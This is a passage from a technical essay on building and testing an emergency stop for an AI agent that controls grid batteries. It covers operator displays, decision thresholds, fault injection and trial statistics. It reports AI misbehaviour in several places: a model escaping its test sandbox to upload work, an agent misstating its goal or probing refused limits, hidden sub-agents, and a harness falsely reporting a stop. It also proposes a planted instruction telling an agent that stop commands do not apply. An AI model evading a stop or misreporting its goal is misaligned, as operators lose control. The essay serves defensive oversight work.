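A list of individual commands would not help the operator much, because the battery agent sends 3,000 setpoints a minute and each may look harmless. OpenAI had a similar problem with a model that spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted test environment to upload its work to a public website. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions is no longer enough for models that work alone for hours or days.

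The operator therefore needs to see the agent's goal and where its recent actions are leading. A count of the commands the gateway has refused would also help, since a run of refusals may mean the agent is looking for a way around a limit. Perez cites an experiment in which a simple monitor detected most violations three to four steps before they happened. In the battery zone, that would be 12 to 16 seconds of warning, if the result applies to grid agents at all.

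The table shows what the screen could display in the earlier example, in which the agent plans to start charging at 17:20 instead of holding 300 MW until 17:30.

| When | Information | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stop | Agent's goal | Charge from 17:20; schedule differs | Agent's plan and the approved schedule |
| | Pending commands | Reduce output by 2 MW per second | Command gateway |
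| | Remaining margin | 63 seconds left to press | Grid operator's own meter |
| After the stop | Command received | 17:21:01 | Command gateway |
| | Agent blocked | No agent setpoint accepted since 17:21:02 | Battery sites |
| | Equipment state | 176 MW and steady | Grid operator's own meter |
| | Sites not responding | 2 sites, at most 4 MW | Command gateway's list of sites |

The agent may misstate its goal, so the screen should always show the approved schedule beside the stated goal. Software outside the agent can compare the two and raise an alarm as soon as they differ, which could be 20 minutes before the output changes.

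The remaining margin tells the operator how long a stop will still be in time:

time left to press = (tolerable deviation − present deviation) / rate of change − stop latency

If other plants can make up for a shortfall of 150 MW and the output is already 20 MW too low, 130 MW remains. At 2 MW per second, the margin is 130 / 2 seconds minus 2 seconds, or 63 seconds. This assumes that the rate stays the same and that the output holds steady as soon as the gateway blocks the agent.

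After the stop, the screen should count a silent site as not stopped. Perez quotes an 1898 rule book for London's Metropolitan Railway that applied the same principle. Drivers had to stop when their train set off a small warning explosive on the track, and if no further signal followed, they had to treat the silence as a danger signal. In the battery zone, two silent sites can supply or draw at most 4 MW between them, so the operator can continue the takeover while a technician investigates.

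One press should trigger both channels of the stop path, so that the operator has nothing more to do if one channel fails. If many sites still report new setpoints from the agent ten seconds after the press, the last resort is to disconnect them in groups. Disconnecting a group of 20 sites removes about 30 MW.

### When to press

A simple rule compares what the operator could lose by waiting with the cost of a stop. The operator should stop the agent when

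probability of harm × loss avoided > cost of stopping

Suppose a stop costs €20,000 in replacement power, staff time and lost income, and would avoid a loss of €10 million. Stopping is justified once the probability of that loss exceeds 20,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.2 percent. Leaving the agent in control is therefore justified only if the operator is more than 99.8 percent sure that no such loss will follow.

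The loss avoided includes only the damage that a stop can still prevent, so if half the damage has already happened, the threshold rises to 0.4 percent. The cost of stopping can change too. Just after a power station fails, the grid may need the agent's help so badly that a mistaken stop costs €500,000, which raises the threshold to 5 percent.

Operators can't judge a probability of 0.2 percent under pressure, so engineers should do the arithmetic beforehand and turn the result into an instruction such as "If you can't explain what the agent is doing, stop it." Such an instruction also fits ISO's aim that operators shouldn't have to consider the effects of pressing the stop.

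The operator may want to look at one more meter before pressing stop. Suppose this takes 10 seconds, always shows correctly whether the agent is faulty, and adds €200,000 to the loss if it is. When the chance of a fault is 1 percent, checking costs €2,000 on average and saves almost €20,000 by avoiding needless stops. When the chance is 20 percent, checking costs €40,000 and saves only €16,000. The cost and the saving are equal at about 9 percent, so the operator should check first only if they think a fault is less likely than that.

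Operators will use a higher threshold than the company's if they expect to suffer for a mistaken stop themselves. Someone who fears for their job may treat a needless stop as if it cost €1 million. They will then wait until the probability of danger reaches 10 percent, which is 50 times the company's threshold. The written promise not to punish mistaken stops removes much of this fear, and a mild fallback state makes the promise easier to keep because a mistaken stop then costs the company little.

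A written rule is not enough to make people act. Pilots must abandon a landing and climb away if their approach is unstable, but Perez reports that they do so in only about 3 percent of such cases. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore. The battery zone's alarm could likewise show the seconds remaining and tell the operator to stop the agent unless he or she can explain the deviation.

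### When false stops become harmful

Even if there are 52 false alarms and only one dangerous fault a year, each alarm has a 1.9 percent chance of being genuine, well above the 0.2 percent threshold. Stopping the agent at every alarm costs €1.06 million a year and avoids a €10 million loss, so the operator should keep doing it.

The benefit disappears at 500 stops a year, or almost ten a week. In practice it will disappear sooner, because each stop makes the next one more harmful. If the agent is offline for four hours each time, ten stops a week keep it out of service for about a quarter of the year. Staff will start to expect false alarms and may look for ways to bypass the stop.

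The company should respond by improving the alarm, because telling operators to be more careful would also make them more reluctant to press stop for genuine faults. A record of every stop and its cause would show which alarms need attention. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not said how many of Control Room's interventions followed false alerts.

### The first minutes of the takeover

Once the agent has stopped, the operator's first job is to find out whether the grid can tolerate the output that the batteries are now holding. The operator could work in this order:

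1. Confirm from the sites' reports that they have stopped accepting the agent's setpoints.
2. Check the grid's frequency, nearby voltages and line flows, and the energy left in the batteries.
3. If the present output is dangerous, change it with the conventional software.
4. Tell the battery owner and neighbouring control rooms what has happened.
5. Arrange replacement power for when the batteries run down.
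6. Ask someone else to start looking for the cause.

The operator shouldn't start by looking for the cause, because the batteries can still do harm in the zone even though the agent no longer can. Nobody should switch off other equipment in the meantime without the operator's agreement. Perez gives the example of a crude oil train parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, on the night of 5 July 2013, held by hand brakes and air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people. In the battery zone, a technician who shuts down the agent's servers as a precaution could also switch off the gateway or the conventional software if they share a power supply with the servers.

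Two people should handle the first five minutes if possible. One looks after the battery zone while the other watches the rest of the grid and makes the calls. A lone operator can leave the zone in its fallback sequence and deal with the rest of the grid first, provided the held output is safe.

### How many zones can one person run?

Nobody can set 200 sites by hand, so the operator chooses one target per zone and leaves the rest to the conventional software. A rough estimate of how many zones one person can run is:

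number of zones = share of time available × time between checks / time per check

If the operator can spend half the time on the batteries and each zone needs a 90-second check every 10 minutes, the operator can handle about three zones (0.5 × 10 / 1.5). These inputs are guesses that a company should replace with times from its own exercises. The estimate does not cover the first few minutes, when a single zone may need the operator's full attention.

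If each person can run three zones, two operators on a night shift could run six of ten stopped zones. The other four would follow their fallback sequence to zero, and the grid would need another 1,200 MW within 35 minutes. One person could instead give all ten zones the same target, but would have no time to adjust each zone to the limits of its local lines. A company should check that it has enough staff or reserves to handle a stop of all ten zones before it lets them share an agent.

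### A stop at 17:20

In this example, the operator is on the phone and misses the agent's change of plan. The zone has no automatic limit, and the alarm sounds when the output differs from its schedule by 20 MW.

| Time | What happens | Output | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:20:00 | The agent starts to reduce the output | 300 MW | 150 MWh |
| 17:20:10 | The alarm sounds; the operator looks for an explanation | 280 MW | 149 MWh |
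| 17:21:00 | The operator finds none and presses the button | 180 MW | 146 MWh |
| 17:21:02 | The last agent setpoint has expired; the sites hold their output | 176 MW | 146 MWh |
| 17:21:10 | 198 sites confirm the stop and two are silent | 176 MW | 146 MWh |
| 17:22:00 | The operator finds the grid short of power and orders a return to 300 MW; a colleague orders replacement power | 176 MW | 143 MWh |
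| 17:23:02 | The zone reaches its target | 300 MW | 139 MWh |
| 17:26:00 | The output starts to fall by 10 MW per minute | 300 MW | 124 MWh |
| 17:56:00 | The zone is at zero but still connected | 0 MW | 49 MWh |

The operator pressed the button 13 seconds before the margin ran out. But the fallback then held output 124 MW too low for a minute, so part of the harm continued after the stop. The operator could correct this at 17:22 only because the conventional software did not need the agent's permission.

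If replacement power arrives five minutes late, the operator can hold 300 MW until 17:31. The zone then reaches zero at 18:01 with about 24 MWh left.

### Restarting the agent

Before anyone restarts or repairs the agent, a technician should copy its memory, plans and inputs, along with the gateway and site logs, to a place the agent cannot access. The agent may keep calculating after the stop and overwrite the information that explains its mistake. The gateway's log for the previous hour would be a small file, containing about 180,000 setpoints.

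Investigators then have to find the cause and show that they have corrected it. In the example, they could replay the recorded price forecast and check that the corrected agent keeps to its schedule. They may not need a complete account of what went wrong. Perez points out that when American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, they set no date for its return and did not require the accident investigation to finish first. Each aircraft could fly again once it had received specified corrections. If investigators can't find the cause, the agent shouldn't regain its former authority.

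A slow investigation makes stops more expensive. If the zone loses €1,000 an hour without the agent, five days out of service cost €120,000, and the threshold for pressing the stop rises to at least 1.2 percent. A quicker procedure makes sense when independent measurements show that the agent was behaving correctly, but it should need the same approval as any other restart, so that nobody can declare a stop needless just to save time.

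The agent also needs accurate data on the equipment. If its records still show 150 MWh in the batteries when they contain only 49 MWh, it may plan to supply 300 MW for half an hour, although the batteries would run out in less than 10 minutes. Staff should compare the agent's figures with measurements from the sites, delete its old schedules and check what power the owner has already sold.

The grid shift supervisor then decides whether to approve the restart and signs a record of the reasons. ISO's 2006 edition allows a reset only where someone pressed the button. If both control rooms pressed their buttons, each has to release its own, so neither can cancel the other's stop. Someone then has to start the agent separately.

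When the agent restarts, it should at first have less authority than before. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that after an incident in September 2026, OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October with their internet access cut off. The battery agent could begin by calculating setpoints while the conventional software runs the zone. It could then control 20 sites, with the gateway limiting their combined output to a change of 0.2 MW per second. If it failed again and a stop took 62 seconds, the excursion would be about 12 MW instead of 124 MW. The supervisor should approve each increase in authority separately, and no increase should be granted just because a set time has passed.

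## Testing the stop before the agent enters service

Most of the battery zone's figures, including the 2-second stop latency and the operator's 60 seconds, are still design targets or assumptions. Engineers should test them before the agent controls real batteries, because after that a failed test can disturb the grid.

### Requirements that a test can fail

Testers need a more specific requirement for the stop than "fast and reliable", which no result would clearly break. For example, no setpoint from the agent may take effect at any site from 2 seconds after the operator's first press until an authorised person resets the stop.

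The test has to define "the agent" to include its sub-agents and any schedules it has uploaded. It should count a setpoint as taking effect when the inverter begins to follow it, which may be later than when the site receives it. If the recorders' clocks can be wrong by 0.1 seconds, a measured latency of 1.95 seconds could be 2.05 seconds, which is over the 2-second limit, so the test should fail any measurement over 1.9 seconds.

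*Stop Means Stop* (2026), which examines software frameworks for building AI agents, breaks a stop into four rules. While a person considers a request for approval, none of the run's controlled actions may execute. A rejected action must never execute. After a resumption, each action may execute at most once. After a cancellation, once the caller has seen that the run has stopped, nothing further may take effect. Every framework that had an approval gate and could run actions in parallel broke the first rule by letting other actions go ahead while one waited for a decision.

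The cancellation rule is too weak for a grid, because software that took a minute to confirm a stop could let the agent keep acting for that minute and still comply. The battery zone's time limit therefore starts when the operator presses stop. The zone also needs a rule about confirmation, because software can report a stop that hasn't happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test of a harness, the program that runs a language model's tools. When the testers interrupted a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported that the command had aborted before completion. In all three trials, the command still ran to the end, and the program then exited with a success code.

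For the battery zone, the main requirements could be:

| Requirement | Limit | Where to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent setpoints stop taking effect | 2 seconds after the first press | Inverter at each site |
| Sites enter the fallback state, even without a message from the gateway | 14 seconds after the press | Inverter at each site |
| Total output holds steady unless local frequency or voltage rules act | Within 5 MW for 5 minutes | Grid operator's own meter |
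| Screen shows a site as stopped only if the site has reported it | Always | Screen and site logs |
| Operator can change the output without restoring the agent | 10 seconds after the order | Inverter at each site |
| Agent stays blocked through power cuts, reboots and the return of communications | Until an authorised reset | Gateway and site logs |

The 14 seconds allow for a last agent setpoint arriving 2 seconds after the press, plus the 12 seconds each site then waits before starting the fallback on its own.

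### Looking for hazards on paper

A hazard analysis lists the ways the stop could lead to harm and traces each one to its possible causes. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, looks for four kinds of unsafe control action: nobody gives a needed order, an order does harm, an order comes at the wrong time or out of sequence, or its effect ends too soon or lasts too long. Each kind has an example in the battery zone that can become a test. The stop signal might never reach the gateway. An operator might stop an agent that is replacing the output of a failed power station. The fallback might start before the gateway has blocked the agent, or a reboot might clear the latch.

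Engineers can also draw a fault tree. It starts from a harmful event, such as "agent still in control after 2 seconds", and branches into the faults that could combine to cause it. If the same power supply appears on the branches for both channels, the channels are not independent.

This work is cheap and finds problems before anyone buys equipment, but it can't correct a wrong assumption. Boeing's analysis of MCAS assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds, and rereading the analysis would not have shown that this was too optimistic. The team should therefore write down every assumption about people, networks and the grid, so later tests can replace as many as possible with measurements.

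### Checking every order of events

Some errors appear only when messages arrive in an unusual order. If three senders each send five messages to the gateway, and each sender's messages stay in sequence, the messages can arrive in 756,756 orders. A model checker is a program that works through every possible sequence in a simplified model of the system and reports any that breaks a requirement. Some also include clocks, so they can check deadlines.

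Suppose the agent has been stopped and the supervisor sends a reset, which gets stuck in a network queue. Before it arrives, the operator notices another problem and presses stop again. The gateway is already blocking the agent, so the second stop changes nothing. Then the old reset arrives and removes the block, leaving the agent free to act even though the operator's latest order was to stop. A tester pressing buttons by hand would probably never produce this sequence, but a model checker should find it quickly. The gateway can prevent this failure by numbering each stop and accepting a reset only for the latest one.

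A clean result covers every sequence in the model, which ordinary testing can't do. But the gateway's real code may differ from the model, and the model may leave out something that happens in practice, such as a message arriving twice. The model usually can't include all 200 sites, because the number of combinations grows too fast, so engineers normally model two or three and have to argue that the others add no new kind of behaviour. Network delays are an input to the model, so the result can't show that real messages will arrive in time.

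### Simulation, real controllers and the finished site

A simulation of the whole zone is most useful for testing the fallback state. Engineers can stop the agent thousands of times, with the batteries full or nearly empty, charging or discharging, and with few large machines running on the grid. They can also trigger the stop in all ten zones at once. They can run the real agent in the simulation to see how it behaves when its commands no longer have any effect. Operators can take part too, and timing them on unannounced faults will provide measurements to replace the assumed 60 seconds.

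A simulator can't confirm the 2-second limit, because its network delays are whatever values its programmer entered. It also can't reproduce physics that its designers left out. A model that included frequency but not voltage would have shown the first 355 MW trip in the Iberian blackout as harmless.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real gateway, stop buttons and site controllers connect to a computer that simulates the grid in real time. The controllers receive measurements as though they were at battery sites, and their outputs feed back into the simulation. This shows how long the equipment takes to respond and how it handles a reboot or a wrong clock. A laboratory might have 10 real controllers and simulate the other 190. If the zone uses four versions of the controller's software, the 10 should include all four, because each may handle an expired setpoint differently. Ten controllers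 can't reproduce everything that happens when 200 real ones reconnect at once.

The factory acceptance test takes place at the supplier's premises, before delivery. The buyer watches as staff check the wiring, the software versions and the response to each fault. Errors are still fairly cheap to correct, but the equipment isn't yet connected to the network it will use.

The site acceptance test repeats the important checks after installation. It can reveal a mislabelled button, a firewall rule that blocks the stop signal, a maintenance connection missing from the drawings, or a battery still on its manufacturer's default setting. A simple program can stand in for the agent and send changes of 0.01 MW per site, so that even a complete failure to stop moves the zone's output by only 2 MW in each round. However, the test covers only the conditions of that day, which probably won't include a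 storm and thousands of alarms.

### Letting the agent calculate but not control

Before the agent is given any control, it can run for a few weeks on live measurements while the gateway blocks its setpoints and conventional software controls the batteries. Staff then learn how often the agent would have deviated from its schedule and how many alarms would have been false.

T&D World's *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI* proposes levels of authority for AI, and such a trial fits within them. At Level 1 the AI advises and people act, at Level 2 it prepares actions for people to approve, and at Level 3 it acts while people can override it. The article limits Level 3 to pre-approved scenarios for locating faults and restoring supply. Battery scheduling is not one of these, so a company that followed the article would keep the battery agent at Level 2 or below, where it could not send setpoints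 every 4 seconds.

North American companies may also want their regulator's agreement to a trial. NERC's *New Technology Enablement and Field Testing* (2024) explains that a field test under NERC's existing process first needs an approved request to write or change a reliability standard, so a company must know which gap in the standards it wants to fill before it can begin. The white paper proposes regional trials outside that process and includes AI among the candidates, but the proposal is only a concept.

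In a trial without control authority, the agent's orders are not carried out, which may make its later decisions unrealistic. If it orders 50 MW more from the batteries, for example, they don't deliver it, and the next measurements show a shortfall that would not have occurred in service.

The trial also provides little evidence about the stop. The gateway may reject 4.3 million setpoints a day, but it blocked the agent only once, at the start, and then kept it blocked for a long period.

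### Faults to inject

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see whether the requirements still hold. The hardware-in-the-loop laboratory is the best place for most of these tests, because nothing there supplies real customers.

| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lost messages | Drop the stop signal on one channel, then on both | With one channel left, the limit of 2 seconds holds; with none, the agent's permission expires and its last setpoint takes effect within 6 seconds |
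| Delayed messages | Hold back a setpoint and release it a minute after the stop | The site rejects it as too old |
| Wrong clocks | Set one site's clock 5 seconds slow and another's 5 seconds fast | Both sites report a clock error and enter the fallback state |
| Full queue | Fill the link with alarms before pressing stop | The stop signal overtakes the alarms |
| Rebooted gateway | Cut its power just before, during and just after the press | It starts up in the blocked state |
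| Sub-agent still running | Start one under another name and let it send setpoints | The gateway rejects them and records the attempt |
| Partial site response | Cut the network connection to 20 sites | Those sites start the fallback themselves, and the screen doesn't count them as stopped until they report |
| Conflicting operators | Send a reset from one control room while the other presses stop | The agent stays blocked |
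| Agent that keeps issuing commands | Replace the agent with a program that ignores the stop and tries every connection | No setpoint takes effect |

The clock test may require a change to the design. A site whose clock is 5 seconds slow would accept a new setpoint for 6 seconds instead of 1, because the setpoint's timestamp is ahead of the site's clock. Each site therefore also has to reject setpoints dated later than its own clock by more than a small tolerance.

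*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking after a shutdown whether sub-agents still have running processes, pending tasks or access. The records that identify related work must be out of the agents' reach, because an agent that could edit them could hide a sub-agent. The paper also warns that a shutdown can stop only activity still under the evaluator's control. A useful test would therefore start a sub-agent on another company's servers and check which of its connections the stop button closes.

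*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests two less obvious test cases. A request for approval may stay on the screen after a stop, and a late click on "Allow" may run the action. To test this in the battery zone, a tester could have the agent request approval to open a breaker, press stop, and have a colleague approve the old request ten seconds later. Killing a program after it starts but before it can receive signals can also leave its work running, so testers should press stop while the agent is starting up.

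*Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky's opinion column about communications networks, proposes a drill that combines several of these faults. Staff ask an agent to make harmless simulated changes, leave some in a queue, and withdraw its permission halfway through. They then check independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. Tsipursky also suggests putting a malicious instruction into a document the agent has to read. For the battery agent, this could be a false market notice that stop commands don't apply during price peaks. The gateway should block the agent whether or not the agent follows the notice.

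Nine faults can form 36 pairs, and most are worth testing, because the disturbance that fills a queue may also reboot a gateway.

Testers also have to make sure that their trials would detect a failed stop. If the agent had no more setpoints to send, a trial would pass even with the stop button disconnected. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested whether language-model agents obey a halt mid-task, and included runs without a halt to confirm that the agents would otherwise have finished. The battery zone's testers could do the same, and could also deliberately switch off the gateway's block. If the recorders still showed a successful stop, none of the earlier successes would be evidence that the stop works.

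### How many successful trials are enough?

If a stop path works with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is pⁿ. To have 95 percent confidence that the success rate is at least p, engineers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

The result has to be rounded up:

| Success rate to demonstrate | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
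| 95 percent | 59 |
| 99 percent | 299 |
| 99.9 percent | 2,995 |
| 99.99 percent | 29,956 |

A stop path that works only 99 percent of the time has just under a 5 percent chance of passing all 299 trials. The probability that a path that passes is good enough also depends on what engineers knew before the test, so it is not necessarily 95 percent.

A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials to demonstrate 99 percent reliability, instead of 299. If engineers correct the fault behind the failure, the count has to start again because the system has changed. They also can't repeat the test until they get a clean run, because a path that works 99 percent of the time would have about a 40 percent chance of passing the 299-trial test at least once in ten attempts.

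A small number of trials can't show that a stop command is highly reliable. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* planned 20 trials for each way of delivering the halt, spread over two OpenAI models and two moments in the task. Stopping in all 20 would support a success rate of only at least 86 percent. Each model had five trials at each moment, and stopping in all five would support at least 55 percent. Small tests are better at finding common faults. If a stop fails one time in ten, 20 trials have an 88 percent chance of catching it.

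The larger numbers of trials are practical for the gateway. If a trial takes three minutes including the reset, 299 trials take 15 hours and 2,995 take 150 hours. Running the whole 35-minute fallback sequence in each of the 2,995 trials would take 73 days. Engineers can test the block thousands of times and the complete fallback less often, as long as they make a weaker claim about the fallback's reliability.

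### Repeating the same trial

The formula works only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which operators will use the stop. Suppose the stop fails whenever more than 5 megabytes of alarms are waiting on the link, which happens in one emergency in five. Engineers who press the button 299 times on a quiet afternoon will record 299 successes, all under the same conditions, but the stop will work in only 80 percent of emergencies.

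Trials can also be partly dependent, for example because everything tested on the same day shares the same network conditions. A rough correction is:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of trials per day and r is the correlation between results on the same day. If engineers run 30 trials a day for ten days and r is 0.2, the 300 trials provide about as much evidence as 44 independent ones. If the stop command worked in every trial, the results would then support a success rate of about 93 percent instead of 99.

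The timing of the press also matters. Suppose setpoints are travelling to the sites for 0.1 seconds in every 4-second round. A test script that always presses stop 1 second after a round begins will never press it while setpoints are in transit. With random timing, about seven of 299 presses should. If a weakness lasts only a millisecond in each round, 299 random presses have a 7 percent chance of finding it, so model checking or a deliberately timed press is a better way to look for it.

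Testers can vary the trials by randomly choosing the battery charge, the direction of power flow, the network load, the stop button and the person who presses it, and by restarting the equipment between trials. Fault injection trials should count towards the 299 only if the faults occur as often as they would in real emergencies. Trials on new equipment, however many, can't include the hidden faults that build up later, so the calculated probability of failure on demand has to account for them.

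The same arithmetic applies to time limits, since each trial either meets the limit or doesn't. If 299 independent stops all take less than 2 seconds, engineers can have 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of stops will do so under the same conditions. They can also use the slowest result as the limit. If it was 1.6 seconds, they can have the same confidence that at least 99 percent of stops will take no longer than that. This works whatever the distribution of the times.

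Estimating the limit from an average and a bell curve is risky. In Byrne and colleagues' laboratory, the slowest reply took 110 milliseconds. A bell curve fitted to the average and the 95 percent figure would put that reply about 80 standard deviations from the average, so it should practically never occur, but it did within an hour.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of operator responses take no more than 60 seconds requires 59 trials in a row within that limit. With 20 operators, each would have to respond about three times. After the first fault they would be expecting another, so the measured times would probably be shorter than in real service.

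### Industrial safety and rocket destruction

IEC 61508, the main international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a function that operators rarely need, level 1 means a probability of failure on demand between 0.1 and 0.01, and each higher level divides those limits by ten. The battery zone's two-channel stop path, at about 0.0011, would be in level 2, just short of level 3. But this figure covers only random hardware faults. For design and software errors, the standard recommends development and checking methods that are stricter at higher levels. An annex on judging software by its record gives about 300 failure-free demands for level 2 and 3,000 for level 3, close to the figures in the table above.

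The standard's committee has only begun to deal with AI. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers using non-AI safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment. The battery zone has this arrangement, with an agent on one side of a simple gateway. A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in development.

Rocket engineers have a similar reliability target but can't test the whole system repeatedly. If a rocket leaves its planned path, a flight termination system destroys it before it can reach people. For the most dangerous flights, American launch rules require a design reliability of 99.9 percent at 95 percent confidence. Demonstrating that by trials alone would mean destroying 2,995 rockets. Engineers instead combine analysis with component tests, and fire a sample from each batch of explosives, assuming the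 rest are the same. A rocket's system has to work for only a short time after its final checks, while a grid's stop path may wait a year between tests.

SpaceX's first Starship test flight, on 20 April 2023, showed that component tests can miss a delay in the stop itself. The rocket left its expected trajectory, and its autonomous safety system issued a destruct command. In its letter closing the investigation, the FAA (2023) wrote that the vehicle broke up "after an unexpected delay". SpaceX said that all the detonators had fired as expected, but O'Callaghan reports in Aerospace America that the rocket tumbled in one piece for 40 seconds. Elon Musk put the time at nearly a minute (Fortune, 2023).

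The charges had evidently failed to open the propellant tanks quickly enough. Musk said the rocket needed a much longer explosive cord and that denser air at lower altitude had probably helped to destroy the rocket. An engineer at another company suggested that a rocket that large needed a bigger explosion. Neither explanation is an official finding, and in late 2023 no public report explained exactly how the system was meant to work. SpaceX's investigation listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system.

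Testers who checked only as far as the detonators would have counted the stop as a success. Testers could make the same mistake in the battery zone if they measured the stop at the gateway while an inverter continued to follow a stored schedule. The zone's output could change by 80 MW in 40 seconds. They can avoid this error by measuring at the inverter, and they can repeat the measurement thousands of times because a stop in the battery zone doesn't destroy anything.

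Starship also shows why a faster decision may not help. A NASA official told O'Callaghan that people typically take three to five seconds to decide whether to terminate a flight, while an autonomous system takes milliseconds. On this flight, the charges took effect so slowly that the seconds saved made little difference.

Older rocket accidents involved the people and instruments around the termination system. In 1996, a Chinese Long March rocket crashed near a village although its termination system worked. A retired US Air Force officer says China decided not to use the system for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. In 2017, a safety officer ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after losing contact with the rocket, which the company traced to a programming error in ground equipment. Tests should therefore include the operator's decision and the meters that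 inform it.

### What AAIGF-E adds

A utility may be able to fit these tests into a wider system of checks on AI. The largest such system written specifically for the North American grid is probably the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), which Suhail Ahmad Rana published as a preprint in April 2026. According to Rana's *AI governance and OT security for critical infrastructure*, it has 111 controls in 11 areas of risk, tied to seven points in a system's life. It supplements NERC's cybersecurity standards.

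Rana argues that no mandatory standard covers the integrity of the AI model, attacks on it, the detection of drift in its behaviour, or the influence of its output on operators. Each of these affects the value of a stop test. If someone replaces the model after the test, or its behaviour drifts, the agent in service may differ from the one engineers tested. If its output leads operators to believe that nothing is wrong, they may not press the stop button, even if it works.

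Rana's framework maps its controls to five existing sets of rules and guidance. One is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, under which organisations should have a way to disengage or deactivate an AI system that departs from its intended use, and should assign responsibility for doing so. This control is sensible, but a company could satisfy it with a written procedure and a named person. It sets no time limit or number of trials, so an auditor could approve a stop path that takes ten minutes. Rana's framework is also new and comes from someone who offers advice on applying it, so its 111 controls are better used as a checklist than as proof that an agent is safe.

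### Evidence for an independent assessor

The test results should be judged by someone other than the people who built the stop path, who already believe that it works. IEC 61508 calls for a more independent assessor as the safety integrity level rises, from a separate person at level 1 to a separate organisation at level 4. For the battery zone, the assessor should at least be independent of the agent's supplier and of the team that wants the agent in service.

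A common format for this evidence may be on the way. In August 2026, EPRI (2026), the American power industry's research institute, announced an initiative called SAFERai.power. It plans an open-source assessment tool and templates for evidence from both the provider of an AI system and the company that deploys it. EPRI says that without a shared framework, every company has to invent its own approach. Until the templates exist, an assessor could ask for:

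- The requirements, with the test that covers each one and any requirement that has no test.
- The hazard analysis, including its assumptions and the measurements that later confirmed or contradicted them.
- The model used for model checking, with a list of what it leaves out.
- A test plan dated before the first trial, giving the number of trials, the pass limit and the method of choosing conditions.
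- Every result, including failures, abandoned runs and trials that staff repeated.
- Original recordings from the inverters and the grid operator's meters, on clocks that the supplier can't change.
- Proof that the test detects a failure when engineers switch off the block.
- A list of every connection that can change a battery's output, and who searched for others.
- The exact versions of the agent, the gateway and the site software during the tests.
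- Operators' response times, with a note of how much warning they had.

Many companies may struggle to supply the recordings. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. That is one person's judgement, but a company can easily check whether it is true of its own systems. The assessor can choose a past trial at random and ask staff to show, from the logs alone, which setpoints the agent sent in the ten seconds before the stop and what happened to each.

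The assessor should also choose some faults that the team hasn't practised, and press the button without telling anyone when.

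## Testing the stop in service

A stop path that passed every acceptance trial can fail a year later. The trials covered only the software versions, site controllers and operators in place at the time, and a grid company gradually replaces all of them.

### How a working stop decays

Tests in service are mainly for hidden faults, which leave the agent working normally and matter only when someone presses the button.

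The conventional software that takes over after a stop may have its own certificate, which could be months out of date before anybody tries to use it. The agent's certificate cannot expire unnoticed in this way, because its setpoints need it every 4 seconds. If technicians set up all 200 sites in the same week, the certificates for the conventional software will also expire in the same week.

A software update can reset a site's limit on the age of setpoints from 1 second to a factory default of 60 seconds. The change isn't noticeable in ordinary operation, because setpoints normally arrive on time, but after a stop, a delayed setpoint could still take effect.

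If a site controller lasts ten years on average, the zone replaces about 20 a year. A spare that arrives with the manufacturer's settings may not contain the fallback sequence, so after a year without tests the fallback could be missing at 20 sites, which now supply 30 MW. A technician may also open a temporary maintenance link to a battery and forget to close it, which leaves a way around the command gateway.

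Staff will also change, though more slowly. If a fifth of the 20 operators leave and are replaced each year, almost half of those on duty after three years will have missed the acceptance tests. They may know where the stop button is but not that the batteries hold their output after a stop, and an operator who expects to lose 300 MW will hesitate to press the button.

### Australia's emergency solar backstop

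Two large field programmes, in Australia and Germany, regularly test whether solar panels, wind turbines and other plants reduce their output when a grid company orders it remotely. Neither programme tests an AI agent, but the orders resemble those an operator may give to the batteries after the agent has lost control. The programmes are useful here because they involve thousands of ordinary sites, some of them years after installation.

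Australia needs such commands because rooftop solar can produce more power than the grid can safely absorb on sunny days when demand is low. AEMO's *Learnings from industry implementation of emergency backstop mechanisms for distributed resources* (2025) defines an emergency backstop as a way to reduce the combined output of small generators when other options have run out. In South Australia, every solar system installed after September 2020 must allow remote disconnection in such an emergency.

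The command passes through several organisations. AEMO, the market operator, directs SA Power Networks, which runs the local network. SA Power Networks relies on "Relevant Agents", which are companies, not AI agents, to disconnect and reconnect the homes. Depending on the state and the equipment, the signal may travel over the internet, through a smart meter or through a separate signalling device. If there are three handovers, each works for 95 percent of homes and failures are independent, the command reaches about 86 percent of homes.

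When installers connect a new internet-controlled system, they typically test the link by checking that the inverter follows a limit sent from the network company's server. That test can't detect a problem that appears later, for example when a homeowner replaces the router.

SA Power Networks therefore tests the system every year. According to PV Tech's *SA Power Networks to test emergency solar shutdown capability across South Australia*, the company planned to cut solar output from about 100,000 homes to zero for less than an hour on 25 August 2026, then let it ramp back up. It wanted to check whether the systems would respond, the Relevant Agents would act quickly, and the homes would reconnect smoothly. The average home was expected to lose about 1.5 kWh of generation. Because the test would last less than an hour, that is an average reduction of more than 150 MW across all the homes,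 or over half of what the battery zone is supplying.

PV Tech's article appeared before the test, so it gives no response rate. SA Power Networks planned to contact the installer or manufacturer of any system that failed to respond or reconnected too slowly, which suggests it expected some failures.

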